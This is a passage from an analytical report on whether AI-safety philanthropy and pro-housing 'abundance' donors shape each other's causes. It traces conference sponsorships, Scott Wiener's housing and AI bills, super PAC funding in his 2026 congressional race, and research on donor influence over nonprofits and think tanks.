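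Sponsorship for the 2026 conference cost between $5,000 and $150,000. The benefits included a logo, tickets and a room at the venue. Sponsors could also pay for a whole track, but the listed benefits didn't include choosing the speakers. If the 2025 prices were similar, the Abundance and Growth Fund's $100,000 put Coefficient Giving near the top of the range. The money bought a friendly relationship with the organizers and a speaking slot or two at most, and it doesn't seem to have bought a session on AI risk.

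The cohosts also disagreed with each other. The Abundance Institute and the Institute for Progress have different records on AI policy, but both helped host the conference in 2025 and 2026, so they evidently don't see the disagreement as a reason to stop working together.

#### How the program changed in 2026

| Conference | Guests | AI on the program | AI safety on the program | Some of the sponsors |
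|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance, September 2025 | Over 600 | About as much as housing | None known | Open Philanthropy, Chamber of Progress |
| Progress, October 2025 | Over 350 | One track of four | No recorded talk | Open Philanthropy, Future of Life Institute, Halcyon Ventures |
| Progress, October 2026 | About 400 expected | One track of three, shared with robotics | Part of another track | Coefficient Giving, Halcyon Futures, Jane Street |

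The announced program for the Roots of Progress Institute's 2026 conference included AI safety in a track called "Security & Resilience", which also covered pandemics, cryptography and supply chains. The institute named Coefficient Giving first among its early sponsors that year, but the funding may not explain the track, because Coefficient Giving also sponsored the 2025 conference, which had no such track. The Future of Life Institute, the sponsor most critical of AI companies, wasn't on the early list for 2026.

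Crawford's own ideas explain the change at least as well. According to the track's description, people achieve safety "intentionally and proactively," by adding up many partial solutions, which is close to what he argued in 2022. AI systems had also become much more capable between the two conferences, and a security program in late 2026 would have looked strange without them. The announced speakers included Piper; Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53; and Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who warns about engineered pandemics.

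## Lawmakers who took up both housing and AI safety, and their donors

Writing a bill about the dangers of AI takes more time and political favors than writing a column about them, and it makes more enemies. Scott Wiener, the San Francisco state senator behind SB 1047 and SB 53, also wrote many of California's main housing laws, and tech donors have supported him for years. If donors ever led a lawmaker from one cause to the other, Wiener is the most likely example.

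### How Wiener came to both causes

Wiener argued for more homes as a city supervisor before California had a professional YIMBY group. His first big state housing law, SB 35, passed in 2017 and made cities that were behind on their housing targets approve qualifying projects without a long review. He then tried to legalize apartment buildings near transit stops across the state. SB 827 died in committee in 2018, SB 50 failed in the Senate in 2020, and SB 79 passed in 2025.

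California YIMBY sponsored all three transit bills. In Sacramento, a sponsor is an outside group that proposes a bill or helps draft it, then lobbies for it. The Phoenix Project's *The Astroturf Network's Choice* says that Brian Hanlon, California YIMBY's chief executive, "is believed to have authored" most of Wiener's housing legislation. The Phoenix Project opposes Wiener and doesn't say who believes this, but nobody disputes that Hanlon and Wiener worked closely.

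Open Philanthropy's first known grant to California YIMBY came in April 2018, about half a year after Wiener's SB 35 became law. Its money therefore can't have led Wiener to take up housing, though it probably helped pay for lobbying for the later bills.

Wiener published an outline of an AI safety bill in September 2023 and introduced SB 1047 the following February. The bill's sponsors were the youth group Encode Justice, Economic Security Action California and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The Action Fund is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research nonprofit to which Open Philanthropy had given several million dollars. Open Philanthropy had therefore funded both the sponsor of Wiener's transit bills and the parent of one of the three sponsors of his AI bill. This is the part of his record that best fits the shared-money theory.

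The same facts have more ordinary explanations. A group with a difficult bill looks for a legislator who is good at passing them, and by 2023 Wiener had that reputation because of housing. He represents the city where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. He had also taken on big technology companies before, with a 2018 net neutrality law that AI safety donors had no reason to care about. That law required internet providers to treat all traffic alike.

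### The people he shares with Abundance Network

In his leaked memo, Zack Rosen wrote that Abundance Network built its San Francisco operation with Wiener's policy and political team. The American Prospect reported that five of the six key staff he listed had come from Wiener's circle. That makes it easier to imagine Wiener influencing the donors' organization than the other way round.

Wiener's former staff don't seem to have brought his interest in AI safety to the network. Rosen's 2025 memo doesn't mention AI, though it came after the very public fight over SB 1047. The network evidently took them on for their knowledge of housing and city politics.

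Scott Wiener's state campaign and Abundant Future, a super PAC that backed him for Congress, have also both paid the firm Bedford Grove. Transparency USA's *Scott Wiener*, a summary of the state campaign's filings, lists about $91,000 in payments to the firm. Abundant Future paid it $22,500 in fundraising fees in April and May 2026. Campaign consultants often work for several committees at once, so the overlap suggests little more than a small professional circle.

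### Who gave to him

Campaign finance records give the date and amount of each donation, which we can compare with the dates of the bills. A donation shows that the donor wanted the candidate in office, or at least wanted to be on good terms with a likely winner. We can't learn from the records why the donor gave or why the candidate holds a view.

Wiener had prepared to run for Congress well before the seat came open. ProPublica's *Scott Wiener Congressional Exploratory Committee* lists $933,920 in contributions to his committee. Abundant Future registered on October 3, 2025 (Abundant Future, 2025), a month before Nancy Pelosi announced that she would retire.

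The Phoenix Project, citing the *San Francisco Chronicle*'s tracker, names five tech donors who gave to both Wiener's campaign and the super PAC Abundant Future. All five had ties to housing or to San Francisco's moderate politics. Together they gave the super PAC $410,000, less than an eighth of what it received from Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards.

| Donor | Tie to housing or abundance | Money behind Wiener for Congress | Position on AI safety bills |
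|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Larsen | Abundance Network | $200,000 to Abundant Future | None known |
| Michael Moritz | Investor in California Forever, the planned city | $100,000 to Abundant Future | None known |
| John Wolthuis | Abundance Network | $50,000 to Abundant Future | None known |
| Jeremy Stoppelman | Early donor to YIMBY organizers | $35,000 to Abundant Future | None known |
| Garry Tan | Backer of the city's pro-housing moderates | $25,000 to Abundant Future | His company opposed SB 1047 |
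| Mark Zuckerberg | California YIMBY | None known | His company opposed SB 1047 |
| Dustin Moskovitz | California YIMBY | None known | Funds AI safety groups |
| Anthropic employees | None known | $202,199 to Wiener's campaign | Their company endorsed SB 53 |
| Public First Action | None known | $3.5 million to Abundant Future | Campaigns for AI safeguards |

Tan is the clearest example of a donor who supported Wiener despite his AI bills. He runs Y Combinator, a startup incubator, which in 2024 organized a letter against SB 1047 that more than 100 founders signed. Two years later he still wanted Wiener, the bill's author, in Congress, probably because the other candidates were well to Wiener's left on housing, taxes and policing.

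Zuckerberg has also been one of California YIMBY's four main donors, and his company, Meta, fought SB 1047. Meta has since put $20 million into a California political committee, which the online tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* lists as dormant. If housing donors could steer Wiener on AI, Zuckerberg should have had as much influence as Moskovitz, but Wiener introduced the bill anyway.

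Moskovitz is the only person in the table known to have funded both causes. He is not known to have given to Wiener's 2026 campaign or to Abundant Future.

#### The AI safety donors

Transformer's *Anthropic*, a page compiled from federal filings, lists 69 contributions from Anthropic employees to Wiener's congressional campaign. Most of the money came from 24 people who each gave $7,000, the legal maximum for a primary and a general election combined. Fifteen of them also gave $7,000 to Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act. These donors seem to have chosen candidates for their work on AI law. Manny Rutinel, who wrote a Colorado AI bill, got $191,863 from Anthropic employees, nearly as much as Wiener, though he has no comparable record on housing.

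Public First Action can't have led Wiener to AI safety, because it didn't exist when he wrote the bills. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* reports that two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded it in November 2025. SB 53 was already law by then. Fortune (2026) traces AI companies' serious interest in American elections back to SB 1047, so at least the political money we can see came in response to the bills.

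### The race for Pelosi's seat

Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had called SB 1047 "well-intentioned but ill informed" in 2024. When she retired, Wiener's main rivals for her seat were fellow Democrats Connie Chan, a city supervisor whom Abundance Network had tried and failed to unseat, and Saikat Chakrabarti, a former Stripe engineer who could pay for his own campaign.

In April, Mission Local (2026) reported that Wiener had raised $3.5 million, 98% of it from individuals, while Chan had raised $459,000. By mid-May, according to Mission Local, Chan had raised about $651,000 and had $72,000 left, while Chakrabarti had about fifteen times as much money as she did. Pelosi then endorsed Chan.

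#### What Abundant Future did

Abundant Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers April 1 to May 13, lists four contributions. Moritz and Laura Skelton Yakovenko gave $100,000 each, the investor Brian Singerman gave $25,000, and Public First Action gave $500,000. AI safety money was 69% of what the committee raised in those six weeks.

The committee spent mainly against Chakrabarti. Mission Local found that it spent over $400,000 opposing him in the last two weeks of May, and the Phoenix Project puts the total at more than $800,000. It's hard to see how this advanced AI safety, except by helping Wiener. Donors to a super PAC give up control over its message, and Public First Action may have trusted the people running Abundant Future to know what would work in San Francisco.

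Chan had outside help too. 48 Hills (2026), a local outlet that favored her, wrote that Wiener and his allies had five times as much money as she did in the primary, and that labor unions provided all the money for a committee backing her. Four days before the vote, Mission Local reported that two new committees, which it called mysterious, had also put $435,000 behind her.

In preliminary results, Wiener had 41% of the vote, Chan about 29% and Chakrabarti nearly 15% (Rodríguez 2026, *Wiener, Chan advance to general election for CA's 11th Congressional District*). California sends the top two candidates to the general election whatever their party, so Wiener and Chan faced each other again in November.

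#### The $3 million in October

Chan raised more than Wiener from July to September, according to *Connie Chan ramps up fundraising, but Scott Wiener still dominant* (Gilman and Zhou, 2026). Wiener had still raised $3 million more over the whole campaign, but the two entered the last weeks with the same amount to spend. In mid-October, Public First Action reportedly put another $3 million toward supporting him. Chan's whole campaign may have raised less than that, according to *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026).

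The October money and the $500,000 from April add up to the $3.5 million that Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists as Public First Action's support for Abundant Future. The Federal Election Commission's page *Abundant Future* shows that the committee has raised $4.93 million in total. If that figure already includes the October money, Public First Action supplied about 71% of the total.

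The FEC page lists $4.66 million under "individual contributions." That heading covers every giver except political committees, so the total can include money from nonprofits like Public First Action as well as from people.

Abundant Future had spent $3.31 million on advertising and other independent campaigning by the date of those figures. Wiener's own campaign had raised $5.7 million by late October, according to the Phoenix Project. Public First Action therefore gave about a third of the money the campaign and the super PAC raised together. The Phoenix Project calls Abundant Future an extension of Abundance Network. The two share donors, but by the end the super PAC was funded mostly by AI safety money.

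Public First Action gave $3.5 million to Abundant Future, by far the largest known payment from AI safety donors to anything with "abundance" or "abundant" in its name. Open Philanthropy's AI program gave $10,000 to the Abundance Conference. Neither gift required anyone in the abundance movement to say anything about AI. The housing donors and the AI donors could back the same candidate for different reasons and never discuss them.

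#### Where the AI money came from

Newspapers and opponents usually describe Public First Action as Anthropic's group. Anthropic has given it $40 million in two equal donations. The company says both were only for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate" (Anthropic, 2026). Assuming the group follows those terms, other donors paid for Wiener's ads. Anthropic's donations could still have made the ads easier to fund, since money for policy work frees other money for elections.

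The other donors to Public First Action are mostly secret because the group is a 501(c)(4). In April, Anthropic was its only disclosed donor, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that by the end of June the group said it had raised more than $80 million. Anthropic had given $20 million of that, so about three-quarters came from others.

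The campaign record lists Public First Action as the giver but doesn't list the group's own donors. They could include Moskovitz and Tuna, people with no interest in zoning, or both. This gap makes the shared-money theory hard to test, because the largest gift in the race may or may not have come from a shared funder.

#### What the candidates disagreed about

*Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Chan questioned at an October debate whether Wiener could be independent with millions in support from an AI-backed group, and that he answered that he had regulated AI. Gazetteer SF reported that her campaign had already accused him of having "cozied up to Big AI" after his side made a parody chatbot of her.

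The Phoenix Project makes the stronger claim that the industry wanted a friendly senator to write weak legislation. SB 53 is weak in several ways, but Wiener's first bill was much tougher, and large parts of the industry spent 2024 trying to defeat it. They would have had little reason to do that if they wanted him to protect them. The claim fits Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, better than it fits the industry as a whole.

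Both candidates wanted to rein in AI but differed on how, according to *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI* (Pho 2026). Chan told Mission Local that she was "skeptical" of AI and would work to limit job losses. By the strict definition used here, her position isn't favorable treatment of AI risk, whereas Wiener's writing of SB 1047 and SB 53 clearly is. Both candidates favored more regulation, but Public First Action presumably wanted the one who had already written two AI safety bills and knew how to get one signed.

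The two candidates took opposing sides on housing, according to Ballotpedia's *Two Democratic candidates running in the general election for California's 11th Congressional*. That made the choice easier for donors who cared only about new homes.

Scott Wiener connects housing and AI through land use in his campaign's technology platform (2026). He wants planners to put data centers in suitable places "without impeding our critical need to build millions of new homes." He also wants more transmission lines, and recycled water for cooling. These proposals take an abundance supporter's approach to AI, while his separate bills address its catastrophic risks.

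#### The result

Wiener beat Chan, who conceded. CBS News projected his win in *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*. On election night, Gilman and Zhou (2026) reported in *Scott Wiener takes commanding lead over Connie Chan in S.F. congressional race* that he led the first count 57% to 43%, with 29% of the votes counted.

He led Chan by 12 points in June, when AI donors had put in $500,000, so he would probably have won without the October money. But the Phoenix Project cited polls in late October that showed a close race, and nobody can say how much closer it would have been without that money.

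Gazetteer SF's *Scott Wiener's super PAC is a dark-money mess* described another committee, Families for an Affordable SF, which paid some of the same people as Wiener's campaign and planned canvassing with the campaign. A 2024 change in campaign finance rules allows some coordination like this. Four days before the election, Chakrabarti complained to the FEC that Wiener's campaign had coordinated improperly with a PAC (Gilman 2026, *Election Extra! Saikat Chakrabarti files illegal-coordination complaint about Scott Wiener PAC*). The FEC usually takes a long time to resolve such complaints.

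### Alex Bores and the AI committees

Bores entered the Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat in October 2025, and his race became the main contest between the AI industry's political committees and those that favor regulation. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reports that super PACs tied to investors in OpenAI began spending heavily after he entered.

Leading the Future, the biggest industry committee, had raised $75.5 million by the end of March, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Nearly all of it came from four people. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. One of the largest campaign donors that could be called pro-abundance was therefore paying to defeat lawmakers who wrote AI safety laws.

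By February, one industry-backed super PAC had spent $1.1 million attacking Bores, and Public First Action's Democratic arm had responded by spending $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reports that a little later the two sides had spent a combined $2.55 million and were showing reporters contradictory polls. Filings up to June 22 show another $1.36 million spent to support him by the Democratic arm alone.

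Anthropic's employees gave Bores $263,000 directly, more than they gave Wiener. Bores isn't known for any major housing law, and no abundance group is known to have endorsed him. Think tanks like the Institute for Progress and the Niskanen Center are charities, which can't endorse candidates, so the lack of an endorsement from them isn't evidence either way. Housing advocacy groups can endorse candidates, but Bores's sponsorship of the RAISE Act gives them no special reason to prefer him.

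The industry's committees did not campaign against Wiener. Transformer's tracker lists no direct spending by any AI committee in his district. The Information reported in June that the committees opposing each other in the race between Bores and Micah Lasher weren't doing so in any other race. Spending against Wiener would have helped Chan, who also wanted to regulate AI, so the industry had little to gain.

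Elsewhere in California, the labels "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety" were at best a rough guide to how committees spent their money. Pro-innovation committees spent about $400,000 supporting Jay Obernolte, the Republican whose FRONTIER Act would put binding duties on AI developers. Pro-safety committees spent about $1 million in a Los Angeles district to replace Democrat Jimmy Gomez with another Democrat, Angela Gonzales-Torres. Obernolte and Gonzales-Torres both won.

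It isn't clear which side spent more. Fortune, using Transformer's figures, reported in late June that pro-innovation groups had spent $22 million on the 2026 elections and pro-safety groups nearly $28 million. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* counted about $28 million for the industry's two main networks and $18.9 million for Public First's. The trackers probably include different committees. Fortune concluded that AI companies were getting very little for their money across 35 elections.

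### Buffy Wicks

Buffy Wicks, a Democrat in the California Assembly, resembles Wiener closely, except on AI safety. California YIMBY endorsed her in her first race, in 2018. Her 2022 law AB 2011 lets developers build homes on land zoned for shops and offices. In 2025 she led the push to exempt most new housing in cities from the state's environmental review law, which had given opponents of new buildings a way to sue.

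She has also written technology bills, but none would require AI companies to plan for a catastrophe, so they don't count as support for AI safety. One that failed in 2024 would have required labels on AI-generated images. Others, which became law in 2025, cover showing people where online content came from and telling apps how old their users are.

She came closest to AI safety as chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which stops many California bills without a public explanation. In August 2024 the committee passed SB 1047 with amendments that softened it, some of them suggested by Anthropic. This could reflect mild sympathy, or a courtesy to a close ally on housing.

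The same main housing group backed Wicks and Wiener in the same years, so both benefited from much of the same donors' money. Yet Wiener, not Wicks, became the country's best-known author of AI safety laws. Living near the industry doesn't explain the difference very well either, because Wicks represents Berkeley, where many AI safety organizations have their offices.

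## Whether money changes positions: studies and rival explanations

Wicks and Wiener had the same main housing backers but took different positions on AI. Two legislators are too few to show whether donors usually change what the people they fund say in public. Economists have studied this mostly by looking at corporate donors, whose interests are easier to identify than Moskovitz's.

### Corporate gifts and comments on federal rules

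When an American federal agency proposes a rule, it has to consider comments sent in by companies and nonprofits. Regulators tend to trust a nonprofit more than a company that would profit from the rule. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) tested whether companies' gifts to nonprofits affect these comments. The study matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of grants from corporate foundations, covering 892 large companies and about 11,000 nonprofits.

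In an average year, the chance that a given company and a given nonprofit commented on the same rule was 0.175%. If the company's foundation had given the nonprofit money that year or the year before, the chance rose by 0.133 percentage points, or 76% of the average. This figure comes from comparing each pair with itself in other years, so a drug company and a patients' group that always comment on drug rules don't count as evidence. A stricter test, which also allows for years when either one was unusually active, gives an increase of 46%. In that test, donations made the year after the comments were not linked to the comments, so companies don't seem to have been rewarding nonprofits for past help.

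Their results also suggest that simply matching donors to grantees can be misleading. When the economists controlled only for the year, a recent donation was associated with a rise of 1.167 points, almost nine times as much. Most of the raw association therefore came from lasting features of the companies and nonprofits, such as an interest in the same industry. Some of it could still be influence. If a company gives to a nonprofit every year, there is no year without a grant for comparison, and steady influence would look like a lasting similarity.

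There is less evidence that donations changed what nonprofits wrote. After a donation, a nonprofit's comment was about 6% of a standard deviation more similar to the company's, a difference that chance could explain. Regulators may still have noticed when a company's recent grantee also commented. In those cases, the agency's published discussion of the final rule was 16% of a standard deviation closer to the company's comment.

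Bertrand and colleagues consider two interpretations. One is that some nonprofits sell their opinions. An association of children's dentists had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay. After the Coca-Cola Foundation gave it $1 million, with no formal conditions, it called the evidence "unclear." The other interpretation is that companies help nonprofits speak up when they already agree. In 2010 Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which works on housing and credit for poor families. A year later both objected to a mortgage rule, arguing that people couldn't afford the down payments. Greenlining had a good reason to say so without the grant, and the economists don't accuse it of deception.

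They think the gifts probably bought some influence, because otherwise each company would have to have found a nonprofit just when the two happened to agree. They also point out that funding a nonprofit that sincerely agrees with the company can mislead a regulator who doesn't know about the money.

No housing group is known to have started commenting on AI rules soon after a Coefficient Giving grant, which would be the abundance equivalent. The AI program's grants to the Foundation for American Innovation look more like help for an ally, since they openly paid for AI safety work that the foundation might not have been able to afford.

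*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated, so even companies seem to give mostly for other reasons. That figure covers gifts to museums and food banks, so we can't apply it to a funder of advocacy groups. Coefficient Giving's housing grants are political by design, and we want to know whether they are also meant to influence AI politics.

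### Foundations, movements and think tanks

Private foundations have less to gain than companies, but they can still redirect a movement. The political scientist Megan Ming Francis argued in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019) that a small left-wing foundation, the Garland Fund, used its money in the 1920s to draw the NAACP, the leading Black civil rights organization, from its campaign against lynching toward education. She calls this "movement capture." The NAACP had another reason to change course, since a Senate filibuster had killed its anti-lynching bill in 1922.

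The sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert found a different pattern in *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986). Foundations mostly gave to the civil rights movement after protest had grown, and they favored professional organizations. The history of housing advocacy is similar, since Trauss was organizing before Open Philanthropy got involved and the big grants went to groups with staff. Donors can influence a movement without changing anyone's mind, because the organizations they fund grow faster than the others.

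#### Think tanks that write about nuclear weapons

The most detailed work on think tanks is about nuclear weapons. *No such thing as a free donation?* reports that all 45 of the leading foreign policy think tanks it covers took money from companies that help make nuclear weapons or governments that rely on them. However, its percentages (58% took money from companies, 91% from governments and 56% from both) imply 42 of the 45. Either figure leaves too few think tanks without such funding for a comparison, so the study couldn't show that funded ones write differently.

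They also interviewed nine current or former think tank analysts and four people who managed grants. All but one or two of the analysts admitted to censoring themselves. Outright censorship was rarer, though one researcher had resigned after a director canceled a project and blamed pressure from its main funder. A grant manager at a weapons contractor said he had little interest in the research but hoped recipients would think twice before contradicting the company. A former grant manager at a foreign ministry described the chance of losing the next grant as the government's main hold over recipients.

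The interviewees weren't a representative sample, and people who feel censored may be more eager to talk about it. Coefficient Giving also differs from an arms company. But the mechanism requires only a funder with known views and a grant that will run out, and many abundance groups have both.

One interviewee thought that having several donors gave analysts more freedom, while another thought that trying to please donors who disagree leads to bland reports. California YIMBY's main donors include Moskovitz and Zuckerberg, and it has said nothing about AI, as we would expect on the second view.

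The researchers concluded that funders have the most effect by deciding who gets to write. An analyst may believe every word of their report and still have the job only because a funder liked that kind of report.

#### Contracts and missing data

*From Direct to Diffuse Donor Influence*, an article published by the American Association of University Professors, examines 72 agreements between the Charles Koch Foundation and universities from 1990 to 2024. Most agreements up to 2013 let donors sit on committees that hired professors. Later ones used the language of academic freedom, and the article argues that they made donor influence harder to see. The contract terms show what the donor wanted, but not what the professors went on to teach. Coefficient Giving's public grant records describe each grant's purpose but usually don't include the contract.

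Researchers often lack the funding data for stronger studies. *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* used a trained program to sort the arguments that conservative think tanks make against climate science, then tried to match those arguments with donors' money. Merging the two sets of data left only 14 observations. Many think tanks don't publish their donors. According to On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025), only 35% of the North American think tanks in its survey disclosed their funding sources, compared with 67% in Asia and 58% in Africa. It also cites a study that found 18 of the top 50 American think tanks disclosed nothing.

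The Quincy Institute, a Washington foreign policy think tank, wants Congress to require nonprofits that try to influence policy to disclose corporate and government donors who give more than $10,000. The rule would cover Nvidia's money but not Good Ventures', because the proposal doesn't mention private foundations or individuals.

### Four explanations for a shared view

If an abundance group and Coefficient Giving both say that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, at least four things could explain the agreement, and more than one may be true of the same group.

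**Influence.** The donor changed the group's view, by argument or by pressure.

**Selection.** The donor chose the group because it already agreed.

**Shared background.** Both got the view from the same Bay Area, effective altruist or economics circles.

Out of caution, a group may avoid saying things its donor would dislike, even if nobody has asked it to. It may then seem to agree with the donor while privately disagreeing.

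| Explanation | When the view appears | What a larger grant does | Silence on AI | After the funding ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | After the first grant | Changes the view more | Gives way to support for AI safety | Support fades, unless the donor really persuaded the staff |
| Selection | Before the first grant | Pays for more work on the same view | Common if the grant was for something else | The view stays, but the group may publish less about it |
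| Shared background | Before the grant, and among similar people with no grant | Nothing | Depends on where the staff came from | Nothing changes |
| Caution | No new view, but criticism stops | Makes the group quieter | Most common before a renewal | Criticism appears |

A grant's size matters relative to the recipient's budget. Half a million dollars can keep a new housing group open but would make little difference to a large university. If influence or caution explains the agreement between donors and grantees, the groups that would close without the donor should change their positions most. Grant size alone does not distinguish these explanations well from selection, because a funder will probably give more to a group whose views it likes. Large grants and strong agreement would then go together even if the money changed nothing.

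Selection and shared background are hard to tell apart, because a funder finds grantees through people it knows. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, lists "favoring people who are concerned about AI risk for jobs and grants" among the AI safety community's habits. The people favored by this kind of selection often come from the same circles. The best evidence for shared background would be people from those circles who hold the view but have never received a grant. Scott Alexander's description of the 2024 Progress Conference is weak evidence of this kind, though some of the guests he met had probably received Coefficient Giving money.

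Caution among grantees is hard to detect because silence alone isn't evidence of it. If a group stopped criticizing AI safety rules after receiving a grant, or started after losing one, that would be evidence.

There is some disagreement about how careful Coefficient Giving's grantees need to be. In the exchange where Muehlhauser described Good Ventures' reluctance to fund some right-of-center groups, a critic guessed that publicly criticizing the foundation or Moskovitz would hurt an applicant's chances. At one point Muehlhauser replied with examples of staff and grantees criticizing leading AI companies. These examples don't answer the critic very well, since a funder worried about AI would have little reason to mind such criticism. A housing grantee attacking SB 53 would be a better example.

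The 2025 Progress Conference, which the Abundance and Growth Fund helped pay for, had no talk on AI catastrophe. A group anxious to please an AI safety funder would probably have included one, so the conference is evidence against strong caution about displeasing funders.

### What the public record could test

The *Hall of Mirrors* method requires observing the same group both with and without a recent grant, so it would not suit the Institute for Progress, which Open Philanthropy funded from its first year. A researcher could instead read what the institute's founders wrote about AI before 2021. This would help to show whether the grants changed the founders' views or Open Philanthropy selected people who already held them. It would not distinguish such selection from a shared background that led the funder and the founders to the same views.

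Groups that first got money from the Abundance and Growth Fund would be better subjects. Many of them already existed in 2024, so a researcher could count how often each discussed AI catastrophe before and after its first grant, and compare it with unfunded groups on Inclusive Abundance's list over the same months. Without that comparison, an increase caused by the news would look like an effect of the grants, because people in general have talked more about AI since 2024.

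Another test is whether grantees' positions change after July 2026, when Caleb Watney took charge of both US AI policy and the abundance fund. If grantees had been ignoring AI because the funder kept the two causes apart, some might now begin to mention it, or critics of AI rules might go quiet. Only five months have passed, so it is too soon to tell.

The Foundation for American Innovation's grants for AI safety ended in 2024. If the grants had influenced it, its AI safety work should have shrunk afterward. Its 2025 advice to the Trump administration concentrated on power and permits, which is consistent with that. But a group that believed in AI safety all along might also have done less work on it without the money, and a new administration was asking for ideas about building. Its publications are dated, so a researcher could at least check whether the change began before the last grant.

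Any of these tests would need a large sample to detect a small effect. Suppose 10% of unfunded groups publicly support binding duties on AI developers. Researchers would need about 200 funded and 200 unfunded groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20% among funded groups, at the usual 5% significance level. The abundance movement has far fewer groups with any interest in AI. If funding raised the share to 50%, about 17 of each kind would be enough. Researchers could therefore use the public record to detect a donor who changes many groups' positions, but probably not one who changes only a few.

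Counting articles instead of official positions would provide more observations, because a group may publish dozens a year. A program like the one in the climate study could sort them, and the dates of Coefficient Giving's published grants are easier to find than those of climate donors' grants were. But articles by the same few people aren't independent observations.

The money expected from AI companies' staff may allow a cleaner test. The timing of the companies' stock market listings has little to do with what a housing group thinks, so if the group's views changed just after the new donors arrived, selection would be a less likely explanation. Selection would still be possible because donors would choose which groups to fund, and the test would require them to agree to be named publicly.

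### The charge that AI safety money buys policy

Critics have made a more direct case about Coefficient Giving's AI grants than about its abundance grants. Coefficient Giving openly seeks AI safeguards, so these critics question whether it gets them by persuading people or by paying for the people who write the rules.

#### The fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022 and given nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. The three senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working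 on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license companies that build advanced AI.

The article also covered grants to think tanks. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had received $97 million in two grants. RAND, a large research organization, got $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on AI risk and $10 million in May for biosecurity. That April, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott sent allies a detailed proposal for licensing AI and asked them to keep it off the public internet. He said about 40 congressional staffers had seen it.

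In the article, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought that talk of extinction would distract Congress from present harms, such as bias and misinformation, and that licenses would protect the biggest companies from competitors. Ethics specialists objected that fellows were working on bills in which their backers had an interest, and pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

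The replies were of uneven quality:

- Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said it had no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. He added that many of its AI policy grantees didn't particularly share its worries about catastrophe, and that limits on the most advanced models would cost big companies more than small ones.
- Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, said it doesn't screen applicants for their views on long-term AI risk or direct them to particular offices. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 had said that the program would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said that applicants needn't share any particular worldview.
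- RAND said the money had no bearing on its recommendations, and that Alstott had wanted privacy because the draft wasn't final.
- CSET said it chose its own research and that some of its staff emphasized present harms.
- Moskovitz said any profit from his Anthropic investment would go back into his philanthropy.

Zwetsloot's answer is the least convincing, because the 2022 document suggests that shared interests mattered at the start. RAND's is more believable. If 40 staffers had seen Alstott's plan by April 19, he had probably started it before a grant made that month could have had much effect. He was already well known among effective altruists, as was RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, who could spend the money as he chose. The funder and RAND seem to have chosen each other because they already agreed.

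The critics could still be right if selection explains the fellows' views, because Congress has few staff who understand AI, and somebody who pays for a dozen more can affect what senators hear even if every fellow is sincere. Zwetsloot himself hoped that government would one day hire enough experts to make such programs unnecessary. The article couldn't show that a senator took a position because of a fellow. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow worked on his licensing plan, but insisted that the senator made his own decisions.

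The claim that licensing was meant to help Anthropic is weaker. Jack Clark, one of its founders, had publicly opposed licensing that June because it looked like "picking winners." Congress also hasn't enacted a licensing law, so any attempt to buy one has been unsuccessful so far.

#### Sacks and Weiss-Blatt

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising President Trump, extended the charge from Congress to the public, saying that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI, Fortune (2025) reported. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology and culture and has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict AI rules or a pause. She traced more than $1 billion to a few donors linked to effective altruism, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

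Weiss-Blatt's October 2026 map has a much larger total, $2.879 billion, with about 71% (a little over $2 billion) from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's own figures for AI safety in 2024 and 2025, plus the $1 billion it expects to commit in 2026, come to just over $1.5 billion, so her figure is not implausible once other years are added. But she mixed past grants with projections, and money not yet spent can't explain people's current views.

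The total also doesn't separate spending on persuasion from other spending. Coefficient Giving's biggest grants, such as Resolution's $160 million, fund technical research. Alignment researchers may get press coverage, but a dollar spent on a computing cluster is unlikely to move public opinion as much as a dollar spent on advertising.

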